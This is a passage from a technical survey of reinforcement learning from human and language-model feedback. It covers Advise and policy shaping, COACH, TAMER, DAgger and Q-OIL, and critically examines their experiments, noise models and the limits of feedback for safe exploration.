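The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent receiving more feedback on actions it takes more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum without any reward from the task.

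One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. The older system, TAMER, learned only the three simpler ones, and it sometimes unlearned a behaviour after praise. For example, when many quick rewards had set a high value for staying still, a single later reward lowered the estimate, and the robot drove off. The experiment had only one trainer, an expert, and didn't test Advise. Advise wouldn't have this fault, because a "correct" always raises the net label count.

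MacGlashan and colleagues identify three useful teaching strategies and say that Advise supports none of them. They are right that it can't use stronger praise for larger improvements, since its labels are all the same size. It also handles praise followed by criticism badly, because the early praise stays in the count until enough criticism cancels it. But they are too harsh about the third strategy, in which the teacher gradually stops praising what the agent has learned. Advise keeps old labels and ignores silence, so the agent doesn't unlearn the behaviour when the praise stops.

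This makes it hard to repair Advise by letting old labels fade. Fading would remove outdated praise for a mediocre move, but also valid praise that the teacher saw no reason to repeat.

*Pref-GUIDE* instead compares scores given close together. Its data come from 50 people who scored agents continuously in three video games, for five or ten minutes per game. The same person often gave very different scores to similar-looking stretches of play, especially in the two games that required exploration. The method therefore takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and learns only which stretches the person preferred within that window. The paper attributes the inconsistency to rising expectations. However, its plots don't show when people gave each score, so carelessness could produce the same plots.

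A teacher's idea of the learner's skill can also be wrong. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent in a grid game and then decide whether an updated version was better. Some of them saw both versions on the board they had just given feedback on. When the update had made the agent worse overall, they chose the better version only 42% of the time. With a board that highlighted the difference between the versions, the figure was 73%. People who assume their feedback has worked may raise their standards too soon. Their feedback would then reflect an action's advantage relative to a policy the agent doesn't have, which would mislead COACH as well.

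### Training in small steps

In the rat-and-chain example from the reviews of the 2013 paper, the trainer stops rewarding each step once the rat has learned it. This is a milder case than the virtual dog. Advise treats a withdrawn reward as silence, so the earlier praise still counts. This does no harm if the agent's state includes its distance from the chain, because approaching is still the right action from far away.

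The difficulty arises when the agent must choose between two of the steps in the same state. Suppose the rat can either touch the chain or pull it. If the agent's own values favor neither action and C = 0.8, three "correct" labels for touching make it 64 times as probable as pulling under the second Advise formula. The agent then rarely pulls the chain, so the trainer has few chances to praise it for pulling.

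Griffith and colleagues reply that the agent's own learning takes over once the feedback stops. That is true if the task itself rewards pulling and the agent still pulls occasionally, but not for the virtual dogs in these studies, which had no reward apart from the teacher's feedback.

### Labels that come late or early

According to MacGlashan and colleagues, people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. Their wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so 6 to 24 actions could pass before the feedback arrived. Advise would assign the feedback to the latest action, which is almost certainly the wrong one at that speed.

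COACH assigns feedback to the action six steps earlier, and progressively less to the actions before that. For ordinary praise and criticism, the share halves for about every 0.45 seconds further back. For a special strong reward, it halves about every four minutes, so the trainer could reward an entire sequence of behaviour at once. TAMER instead divides each piece of feedback among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before it.

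A fixed correction for delay assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion of the learner. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes evidence that people step in earlier when a robot seems more competent, and treats when they step in as a sign of how much error they will tolerate. Early and late interventions could therefore mean different things even if they point to the same mistake.

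People sometimes give feedback before the action, like the hints in the kitchen experiment of Thomaz and colleagues. Participants could attach a reward to a particular object, and 8 of the 18 gave fewer than half of these rewards to the object the robot had last used. Shifting a hint back in time would move it further from the action the person had in mind.

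## Feedback models for large state spaces: neural networks and language models

Advise counts the labels for each action in each state, so a label helps only if the agent returns to that state. On a 5×5 board this happens often, but a robot arm whose joints can take any angle and speed almost never returns to exactly the same state. In Reacher, a standard simulation in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, eleven numbers describe each state. Rounding each of them to one of ten values would still leave 100 billion states. In almost every state, the net label count would be zero, the feedback model would return its prior for every action, and the teacher would have no effect.

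### A network in place of the counts

The agent needs a model that also applies a label to similar states. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, use a neural network for this and call the method Deep Policy Shaping. A longer version, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, gives the details. The network takes the state as input and, for each action, outputs a number y between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the action is optimal. The outputs don't have to add up to 1, so several actions can be optimal at once, as in the first Advise formula.

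The teacher's consistency C enters through the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If the network's estimate is y, the two labels have these probabilities:

Pr("correct") = C · y + (1 − C) · (1 − y)

Pr("wrong") = (1 − C) · y + C · (1 − y)

The loss is the negative log probability of the teacher's label. At C = 1 this is cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions. At C = 0.5 both labels have probability 0.5 whatever y is, so the network learns nothing from the labels.

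Suppose the network gives an action a probability of 0.99 and the teacher calls it "wrong". Cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.6, and training lowers the estimate sharply. With C = 0.8, the loss is 1.58 and the gradient is only about 3% as large, because the teacher most likely made a mistake.

Wei and colleagues say that this loss matches the original method when states recur. Both use the same label probabilities, but they give different estimates of whether an action is optimal. After a single "correct" label with C = 0.8, Advise gives a probability of 0.8, while the loss is lowest at y = 1. After six "correct" and four "wrong" labels, Advise gives 0.94, while the loss is lowest at y = 0.67. Advise assumes that the action is either optimal for all ten labels or for none of them, whereas the loss treats the action as optimal with probability y separately for each label. A network trained for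 long on a few labels can therefore output a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the labels justify.

Two further features limit this overconfidence. The first is an ensemble: several sets of outputs share the lower layers of the network, and the agent uses their combined estimate. Where the teacher has given many labels, the members should agree. Elsewhere they tend to disagree, which moves the average towards the middle. The second is a clamp that keeps every output between 0.5 − β and 0.5 + β, with

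β = 0.5 · αᵗ

where t is the number of time steps and α is slightly below 1. In the experiments β halved every 23,000 steps at the fastest setting and every 231,000 at the slowest. As β approaches zero, all outputs approach 0.5 and the agent relies on π_R alone. Mistaken labels therefore lose their influence eventually, which they never do in Advise, but correct labels lose it at the same rate.

### The arm-reaching tests

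Wei and colleagues tested the method in Reacher. The arm could turn either joint in either direction or do nothing. It earned 1 point for each step spent within 0.015 units of the target, and each attempt lasted 50 steps. The teacher was a previously trained agent that approved any action with a Q-value within 2.5% of the best. The experimenters flipped 0%, 25% or 40% of the teacher's labels at random and gave Deep Policy Shaping the true value of C. Feedback stopped after 10,000 steps, or 200 attempts.

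One comparison was with plain deep Q-learning (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network and had no teacher. The other was with a method by Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, which trains a second network, H, to predict the teacher's label as a number from −1 to 1. The agent takes the action with the highest

α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a)

and α_h shrinks towards zero over time. This is action biasing with a network in place of the table. It has no setting for the teacher's reliability, although H does adapt to noise in part. Given enough labels from a teacher with C = 0.6, it predicts about 0.2 for a good action instead of 1.

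Arakawa and colleagues found that DQN-TAMER beat both of its components in a maze and a taxi game. The simulated teachers approved of any move that reduced the distance to the goal, but often responded a step or two late. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* doubts that this feedback resembles that of real people, who favor praise and change their standards.

Feedback from people is expensive, so a designer can rarely afford to try many settings. For this reason Wei and colleagues ran each method once with each of 100 randomly chosen settings. They also reported the best of ten settings, with ten runs each. The scores are areas under the reward curve, in millions:

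| Correct labels | Settings | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Average of 100 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 75% | Average of 100 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | Average of 100 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| 100% | Best of 10 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| 75% | Best of 10 | 15.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| 60% | Best of 10 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 13.5 |

With untuned settings and perfectly accurate labels, Deep Policy Shaping did significantly better than both plain DQN and DQN-TAMER. When 75% of the labels were correct, its lead over plain DQN was not significant (p = 0.07). When 60% were correct, feedback no longer helped, and DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than plain DQN, which had no teacher. With the best settings, even labels that were 60% correct raised both methods' average scores, though only DQN-TAMER's gain was significant. These tuned scores are probably a little too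 high because each is the best of ten noisy averages. Plain DQN had only one setting, so its score does not have this bias.

The exploration schedule gave the feedback a lot of influence early in training. The agent used Boltzmann exploration, and the temperature started at 100 and was still about 67 when the teacher left. At that temperature, a Q-value 1 point higher makes an action only 1.5% more likely, so π_R was almost uniform and the feedback network determined most of what the arm tried. By step 200,000 the temperature was below 0.1 and the Q-values dominated. The test therefore mainly measures whether labels can direct early exploration, when a mostly wrong network would do the most harm.

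No people took part, and the errors were independent of one another, as the model assumes. Wei and colleagues also leave open what happens if the assumed C is wrong, as it usually is with a human teacher.

### What takes the place of the prior

The tabular method favors no action in a state without labels. A network can favor some actions over others in any state, including states unlike any the teacher has seen.

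Before training, the network's outputs depend on its random starting weights. Small weights give outputs close to 0.5, while large ones give arbitrary preferences. The designer can choose another starting point by setting the constant term (the bias) of each output. A bias of −1.1, for example, gives a probability of about 0.25. Training then changes the bias.

The balance of the labels can affect what a network predicts after training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured how predictions change as inputs become less like the training data. In eight datasets of images and text, the predictions tended towards the constant that would give the lowest loss if the network ignored its input. In their analysis, unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the biases determine the output. They also found exceptions,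 such as images altered to fool the network. Their results concern inputs with many dimensions and may not apply to the eleven numbers that describe the Reacher arm.

If they do apply, the loss in Deep Policy Shaping determines the constant. Suppose a fifth of the labeled actions are optimal and C = 0.8. The teacher then says "correct" 32% of the time. The best constant output under this loss is 0.2, the true share of optimal actions, while ordinary cross-entropy would give 0.32. The correction for noise produces a sensible prior as long as the teacher fits the model.

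A kind teacher's errors are mostly praise for bad moves. If half the moves are good, the teacher in the earlier example gives accurate feedback 65% of the time but says "correct" 75% of the time. With C = 0.65, even an output of 1 predicts only 65% praise, so 1 is the best constant output. A network that fell back on this constant far from any labeled state would treat every action there as optimal.

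Each action also has its own output and therefore its own constant. If moving up was right in 60% of the labeled cases and moving down in 10%, the network may favor up over down by 6 to 1 in a state unlike any of the labeled ones. Advise would favor neither. The network's preference helps if up is usually right, but it does harm in states where up is wrong.

The agent may reach such states because of the feedback. *CueLearner* points out that each correction moves the agent's actions away from those the person judged, and that the feedback model is less reliable for these new actions. Its remedies are to collect new feedback on the corrected actions or to limit how far a correction can move them. New feedback can't be collected once the teacher has left, as in the Reacher tests.

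The outputs must also be calibrated, so that actions with an output of 0.8 are optimal 80% of the time. The product rule treats each output as the probability that an action is optimal, but Wei and colleagues report only rewards, so their results don't show whether the ensemble was calibrated.

### Advice in words

Language also lets one remark apply to many states. For example, "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me" gives a good reason to move wherever the obstacle is. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) used sentences like this to help an agent play Frogger on maps it had never seen.

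A translation network is trained to turn each sentence into the 3×3 grid of squares around the frog and the action taken. In a new state, the agent finds the training sentence that best fits the current squares paired with some action. It then calculates how well that sentence fits each available action, turns the results into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and multiplies them by π_R. This is the product rule of policy shaping, with a temperature instead of C setting the strength of the advice. The temperature rises during learning so that the advice fades.

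A grammar based on human remarks generated the sentences, and it used a random rule 20% or 40% of the time to imitate mistakes. On three new maps, agents with either set of sentences learned faster than both Q-learning and a policy-shaping agent that had only the recorded states and actions. On two of the maps, when moves always worked as intended, the agent whose sentences had more errors learned faster. Harrison and colleagues suspect the errors kept the network from fitting its training data too closely.

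They conclude that language carries knowledge that past observations alone don't. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the language agent also had a neural network that could generalise. A network trained on the same squares and actions without any sentences might have done as well.

Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, replaced the artificial sentences with 1,935 explanations written by online workers. One network learned to caption a picture of the game with advice. A second used the picture and the advice to score each action. The agent took a weighted sum of these scores and its own policy's output, and the weight of the advice fell to zero after about 6,000 of the 10,500 games.

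When the only rewards were 400 points for reaching the goal and −20 for dying, the agent without advice learned to avoid risk by staying put. The advised agent learned to reach the goal and continued to do so after the advice ended. The source of this considerable gain is unclear, because the second network also received the picture as input and had learned from examples of actions that people recommended. It could have imitated those actions without using the words.

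### An adviser whose uncertainty sets its weight

A language model can replace the human teacher entirely. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, trained BERT, an early language model that is very small by today's standards, on the correct action in 21,500 states of a grid game where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. BERT chose the right action 90% of the time.

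To measure the adviser's uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo dropout. The program runs the same question through the network several times, switching off a random 10% of its units each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. The entropy H of this average, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all actions equally likely), sets the weight of the advice:

π(a) = (1 − H) · P_adviser(a) + H · P_agent(a)

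This is a weighted average, although they describe policy shaping as a multiplication. It avoids the main fault of a plain average, since an adviser with no opinion has H = 1 and leaves the agent's policy unchanged. But the weight depends only on the adviser's certainty, not the agent's. Suppose the adviser gives west a probability of 0.97 and each other move 0.01, so H = 0.12, while the agent has learned from many games that north is right with probability 0.99. The agent then goes west 85% of the time under the average, but would do so only 25% of the time under the product, which also takes the agent's certainty into account.

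Over 3,040 games, the areas under the reward curve were:

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Entropy sets the weight, with dropout | 4,319 |
| Adviser without dropout | 4,240 |
| Adviser's weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 | 2,978 |
| No adviser | 938 |

The adviser more than quadrupled the score, but dropout, which was meant to correct the adviser's overconfidence, added only 2%. With a single random seed, a difference of that size could be chance. Dropout also reduced the calibration error, the average gap between the adviser's confidence and its accuracy, only from 0.16 to 0.15. In a fifth of the cases where the advice was wrong, H was still below 0.5, so the bad advice had more than half the weight.

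In the third row, reward declined as the adviser's weight fell, which suggests that the agent had learned little of the task. When the weight is set by entropy, the weight stays high as long as the adviser is confident, so the top score may mostly reflect BERT's advice.

Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in a direct successor, *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They keep the weighted average but train BERT on routes from a planning program, which raises its accuracy to 99%. In the small version of the game, the agent succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 94% without dropout and 5.9% without an adviser. These figures again come from one seed, and reinforcement learning is hardly necessary with an adviser this accurate.

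Bhatta and colleagues interpret their calibration error of 0.20 as a sign of reduced overconfidence. At 99% accuracy, though, a model can hardly be overconfident, so nearly all of the error must be underconfidence. The formula therefore gives good advice too little weight.

### Products, averages and overrides

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024) comes closest to the original rule. It uses the language model's action probabilities as the prior and the Q-values as the evidence. The agent draws a few candidate actions from the language model and chooses among them according to their Q-values. This approximates a true product, but the agent can't choose an action that isn't drawn. If the model gives north a probability of 0.1, there is a 59% chance that none of five draws will be north.

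In *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (2025), the language model's policy picks a general action and a second policy determines how to carry it out. The paper's formula looks like this product, but the two probabilities it multiplies are for different choices, not for the same action.

Keeping the adviser's full set of probabilities helps, whatever the rule. In a simulated network-defense task, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) reports that, after the advice ended, the average reward was about 68 if the adviser had given probabilities and about 59 if it had named a single action.

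Many recent systems let the language model override the agent. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) use dropout in the agent's policy to estimate its uncertainty, and consult a language model when the agent is uncertain. If the model names a valid move, that move replaces the agent's. On Frozen Lake maps of the size the agent had trained on, this didn't consistently improve performance. On smaller maps, the agent alone almost always failed. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached the goal 95% of the time on a 4×4 grid, but with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models it rarely or never did. The agent consulted the model at every step on these smaller maps, so its uncertainty didn't help select when to ask.

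The language model's prompt also included the agent's proposed move. *ASK in the Dark* (2026), a follow-up in which the agent sees only part of the map, found that small models given the original prompt changed the agent's move in at most 1% of steps. Adding a map of the explored area and a record of past moves raised the success rate in one game from 53% to 70%. An adviser that mostly repeats the agent's proposal provides little independent evidence, so multiplying its answer by π_R would count the agent's preference twice.

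Vision-language models could label a robot's actions directly, but the recent examples turn the models' judgements into reward. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a reward function on a model's ratings, and *GoalLadder* (2025) derives a reward from a model's comparisons of states.

### Can the agent trust a language model's confidence?

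If a model produced an accurate confidence with each label, the agent could use that confidence as the value of C for that label, which would solve the problem of choosing C. A label with 90% confidence would multiply the odds by 9, and one with 60% confidence would multiply them by 1.5.

Language models don't usually meet this standard. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) note that a model's confidence is often only weakly related to whether it is right, and that repeated calls with the same question tend to reproduce the same error. Advise assumes that errors are independent, so it would count each repetition as new evidence.

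In their experiments on two simple navigation tasks, agents that followed unfiltered advice from small language models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) at nearly every step did significantly worse than agents that never asked. A controller that estimated beforehand whether an answer would help enough to justify the call made about 80 calls instead of 3,400. It raised the return by 0.03 in one task and made no measurable difference in the other. Making the same number of calls early in each episode worked about as well, so the benefit came mainly from asking less. Larger models might give better advice, but these tests don't show whether their confidence would be more accurate.

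*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning on question answering harms calibration, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise confident guessing. Adding a reward for accurate confidence substantially improved calibration, including on kinds of questions outside the training data, without much loss of accuracy. An adviser trained this way could supply the C that Advise needs, although its confidence about moves in a game would still need checking against moves known to be right or wrong.

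## No teacher, an occasional teacher and a teacher who is always there

An agent can learn from reward with no teacher, use occasional labels from a teacher, as in policy shaping, or depend on a teacher who is always present. A language model can comment on every move an agent makes, but a person can't do that for long, so with human teachers it matters how much of their time a method needs and what the agent does after they leave.

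### Policy shaping between the extremes

Without labels, or at C = 0.5, a policy-shaping agent learns from reward alone. If C is close to 1 and there are many labels, the labels outweigh what the agent has learned from its own games, and it does what the teacher approves of. At the junction, one "correct" label from a teacher with C = 0.99 raises the probability of north from 0.1 to 0.92, and a second raises it to 0.999.

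Each label applies only in the state where the teacher gave it, so the agent can follow the teacher at the junction and act independently two squares away. Its Q-values still describe the original task, even in states where it follows the teacher. Methods that rely on constant supervision differ on both points, and they vary in what they require of the teacher.

### Learning only from the teacher's evaluations

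Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did not use the task's reward. Their system, TAMER, learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how positively the teacher will respond to action a in state s. After each response, the agent adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error in its prediction. It then takes the action with the highest Ĥ, without adding up the responses it expects for later actions. When the teacher is silent, Ĥ stays the same, since the teacher may have stopped paying attention or left.

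The agent doesn't explore on purpose. If it keeps making a bad move, criticism lowers Ĥ for that move until another move has a higher Ĥ. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tests, but they note that the agent needs some other way to explore if the teacher doesn't know the value of some actions.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the strongest methods without a teacher had learned nothing by then. Those methods eventually reached between 3,000 and 586,000 lines per game, but they needed 1,500 to 5,000 games. Most of the teachers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further, and the agents' policies didn't change after that.

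A TAMER agent is limited by its teacher's judgement, which can be better than the teacher's play. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used a neural network for Ĥ and trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents often scored higher than the people who had trained them. Several methods that learned from the game's score had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270, even with days of training. The feedback only had to train the network's later layers, because Warnell and colleagues had already trained its image-processing layers on screens from random play.

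The Tetris results suggest using a teacher early and reward later. Knox and Stone (2010) did this in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, where agents learned from reward after a person had trained them.

### Asking for the right action in every state

An agent can also learn by copying a person. In the simplest version, the person performs the task and the agent learns to predict the person's action in each recorded state. One mistake can then take the agent to a state the person never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

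*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much these errors can compound. Suppose the task lasts T = 100 steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the agent errs in ε = 1% of the states the expert visits. If the agent simply copies the expert, its total penalty is guaranteed to exceed the expert's by at most T²ε. Here that bound is 100, the highest total penalty possible, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

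Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the expert's answers in the states that the agent itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent learns to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The agent performs the task with the policy it has learned.
3. The expert gives the right action for every state the agent visited.
4. The agent adds these answers to all the earlier ones, learns from the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

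With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the agent visits and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. But if a single step can ruin the rest of the game, as when Pac-Man walks into the ghost, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

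DAgger and policy shaping both give the agent information about the situations its own actions lead to. But DAgger needs the expert to name an action for every visited state, and it has no reward to check the answers against. If the expert misjudges the junction, so will the agent. DAgger's guarantee is also relative to the expert's own cost, and nothing in the method pushes the agent to do better than the expert. Supplying so many answers is easier if the expert is a program. Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner as the expert in Super Mario Bros. and a person in a racing game.

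### A teacher who takes over

In later methods, the person watches the agent and decides when to help, taking over when something goes wrong. HG-DAgger imitates the person's actions during these takeovers. HIL stores the person's actions with the agent's own experience and learns from the reward that followed. RLIF treats a takeover as a punishment for what the agent did just before it. All of these methods require someone to watch continuously, even if they rarely act. This is the main objection raised in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025).

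These methods make different assumptions about why people take over and how good their corrections are. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested these assumptions with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. A separately trained agent estimated how good each state and action was. By these estimates, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person was about to take over, but in the steps before a takeover, the robot had stopped making progress.

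The participants' corrections were often poor. On average, an action during a takeover implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. Almost a third of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These figures may somewhat understate the quality of the corrections, because the agent that supplied the estimates had learned one way of doing each task and may have underrated actions that suited a different way. Still, treating every correction as right is the same mistake as assuming C = 1 in Advise.

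Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The agent receives a small bonus for each action that the person took, and it keeps two sets of value estimates. The task values come only from the task's reward. The optimistic values, which the agent uses to improve its policy, follow the rule

optimistic target = reward + bonus + γ × task value of what comes next

The separation matters because a takeover begins where the robot was failing. In most experiments, the bonus was 0.025 per step and the reward for completing the task was 1. With a single set of values and γ = 0.99, a takeover of 40 steps would be worth about 0.83 in bonuses. This value would spread back to the earlier states, and the agent would learn that getting stuck is almost as good as succeeding. With two sets, each corrected action gains 0.025 and the states before the takeover gain nothing. In tests, agents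 with a single set of values failed when the bonus was large, while agents with two sets performed steadily with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

Q-OIL is thus close to action biasing, since the bonus affects the choice of action but never enters the estimates of future reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade as takeovers become rarer. But the full method also imitates the corrections slightly, with a fixed weight, so bad corrections may still have some influence at the end.

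When four people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL learned faster than the alternatives and needed fewer takeovers. The team also used it to improve a two-armed robot controlled by a pretrained model that turns camera images into movements. After training with Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. It never succeeded after training with a method that combined reward with imitation of the corrections. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the other method, a difference that could be due to chance. The backpack difference is too large to be chance variation between attempts, but it appears to come from a single training run of each method.

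The experiments with simulated supervisors are better evidence for the reasoning behind Q-OIL. Methods that only imitated the corrections were competitive when the corrections were flawless, and Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest supervisors.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What defines success | After the teacher leaves | Can the agent surpass the teacher? | Attention needed | If reward and teacher disagree |
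|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Reward | No teacher to lose | Yes | None | Does not arise |
| Policy shaping | Reward | Keeps learning; old labels still count | Yes | Occasional labels | Depends on the strength of each side's evidence |
| TAMER | The teacher's approval | Stops improving | Yes, if the teacher judges better than they perform | Close attention, perhaps only for minutes | Agent follows the teacher |
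| DAgger | Matching the expert | Stops improving | Not by design | An answer for every visited state | Agent follows the expert |
| Q-OIL | Reward | Can keep learning | Yes | Continuous watching, occasional control | Agent mostly follows the reward |

Most of these differences come from whether the agent has a reward to learn from. An agent with a reward can keep learning without the teacher and find moves that the teacher never considered. But someone has to write the reward function, and the agent will learn any faults in it. A TAMER agent needs no reward function, and its teacher can change the goal partway through training. To do the same in policy shaping, the teacher would have to give enough new labels to outweigh both the reward and all the earlier labels.

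The attention column is hard to judge because the feedback rate L measures how often a person comments rather than how much they watch. Someone who comments on a random tenth of an agent's moves may have to watch nearly all of them. Over 300 games of 30 moves, that could mean watching nearly 9,000 moves to give 900 labels. Fifteen minutes of close attention to a TAMER agent could easily be less work. With Q-OIL, people controlled the two-armed robot for only 11% to 18% of the training steps, but they had to watch the rest as well. They also had to put the objects back after each attempt, so someone would have had to be there anyway.

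The practical advantage of policy shaping is that even occasional labels help, as Griffith and colleagues found, and the teacher can leave at any time. By contrast, if a DAgger agent's expert leaves after the second round, the agent keeps whatever errors it still has.

### Labels do not make exploration safe

In policy shaping, the teacher labels an action after the agent has taken it, so the label comes too late to prevent a mistake, even one as serious as driving off a cliff.

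Labels don't rule out a second mistake either. Suppose one of four moves is disastrous and the agent's own values favor none of the four. With C = 0.8, one "wrong" label lowers the probability of the disastrous move from 0.25 to 0.077, a second lowers it to 0.020, and a third to 0.005. After three such labels, an agent that passes through this state 1,000 times would still make the move about five times on average.

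Because the teacher is sometimes wrong, reaching a net count of −3 takes five labels on average. If the teacher comments on half the moves, the agent has to make the disastrous move about ten times to get those five labels.

Raising C gives more weight to each "wrong", but also to mistaken praise. At C = 0.99, one mistaken "correct" for the disastrous move would raise its probability from 0.25 to 0.97.

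In a game like Pac-Man, reward provides much stronger protection than labels. With the learning rate and temperature that Cederborg and colleagues used, a single death lowers the Q-value of the fatal move by about 25 points, which divides the odds of the agent choosing it by about 17 million. Labels therefore matter most for harms that the reward function leaves out. There they are the agent's only protection, and they never reduce the probability of a harmful move to zero.

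A careful teacher can lower the risk of the first mistake by criticising a step towards the cliff before the agent reaches the edge. Praise for a safe move also helps, because under the second Advise formula it makes all the other moves less likely, including those the agent has never tried. Three "correct" labels lower the probability of each other move to about 0.015, which is still too high if one of those moves is fatal and the agent returns to the state often.

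Preventing the first mistake requires intervening before the agent acts. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes a method in which a person watches the agent during training and blocks catastrophic actions. A classifier trained on the blocked actions can then block dangerous actions itself. Zhang and colleagues compare blocking to strong negative feedback, which fairly describes what the agent learns from it. But blocking also prevents the accident, which feedback can't do.

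Blocking requires constant attention until the classifier is reliable, and the person has to react in time. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people supervising robots tended to wait until progress had stalled before taking over, and the model that best predicted their takeovers used a history of nine steps. People might react faster to a robot that was about to break something, but these tasks involved little danger, so the study can't show whether they would. DAgger is no safer than policy shaping in this respect, because in its simplest form the agent acts on its own after the first round and the expert gives the correct actions afterwards.

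### Choosing when to ask

A teacher with little time can help more if the agent asks about the moves where feedback is most useful. Erskine and colleagues designed an agent that plays a whole game, then asks the teachers about the moves it is least sure of. Since the questions come after the game, a teacher doesn't have to watch it live.

The most practical test was a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chose when to give insulin and how much. The table shows the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, over 2,000 training episodes:

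| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Choosing the questions helped all three patients, but most of the gain came from having any feedback. For the adult, random questions added about 20 percentage points, and choosing the questions added another 8. Labels alone wouldn't make it safe to train such an agent on a real patient, because even with chosen questions, the simulated child spent almost half of the training time outside the healthy range.

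In Taxi, a grid game with many workable routes, choosing the questions instead of asking at random made almost no difference. The area under the learning curve was 201.3 without feedback, 209.2 with random questions and 209.8 with chosen ones. Erskine and colleagues suggest that an agent in such a game is often uncertain between several good moves, so the answer hardly matters. To test this, they built Frozen Lake maps in which every route to the goal led through one or more narrow gates. The advantage of chosen questions grew from 1% on the easiest of these maps to 12% and then 38% on the harder ones. This supports their explanation, although the advantage was 6% on an open map, higher than on the easiest map with a gate.

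Their measure of uncertainty may not pick the most useful question. With four moves, it peaks at a probability of 0.25, so at the junction it would rank east (0.2) first and west (0.6) last. But with C = 0.8, a label for west is expected to provide about 0.27 bits of information about which move is best, compared with 0.18 bits for east. Ranking the moves by this expected information might work better, but the experiments only compared their measure with random questions.

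Muraleedharan and Anamika use progress instead of uncertainty to decide when to ask. Their agent, SPARQ, asks for help if its results have become clearly worse or haven't improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only a fixed number of questions and has to wait for a while after each one. The people supervising the robots in the Q-OIL study also stepped in when progress stalled.

The test task was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program in place of the human teacher:

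| When the agent asks | Success rate | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 0.66 |

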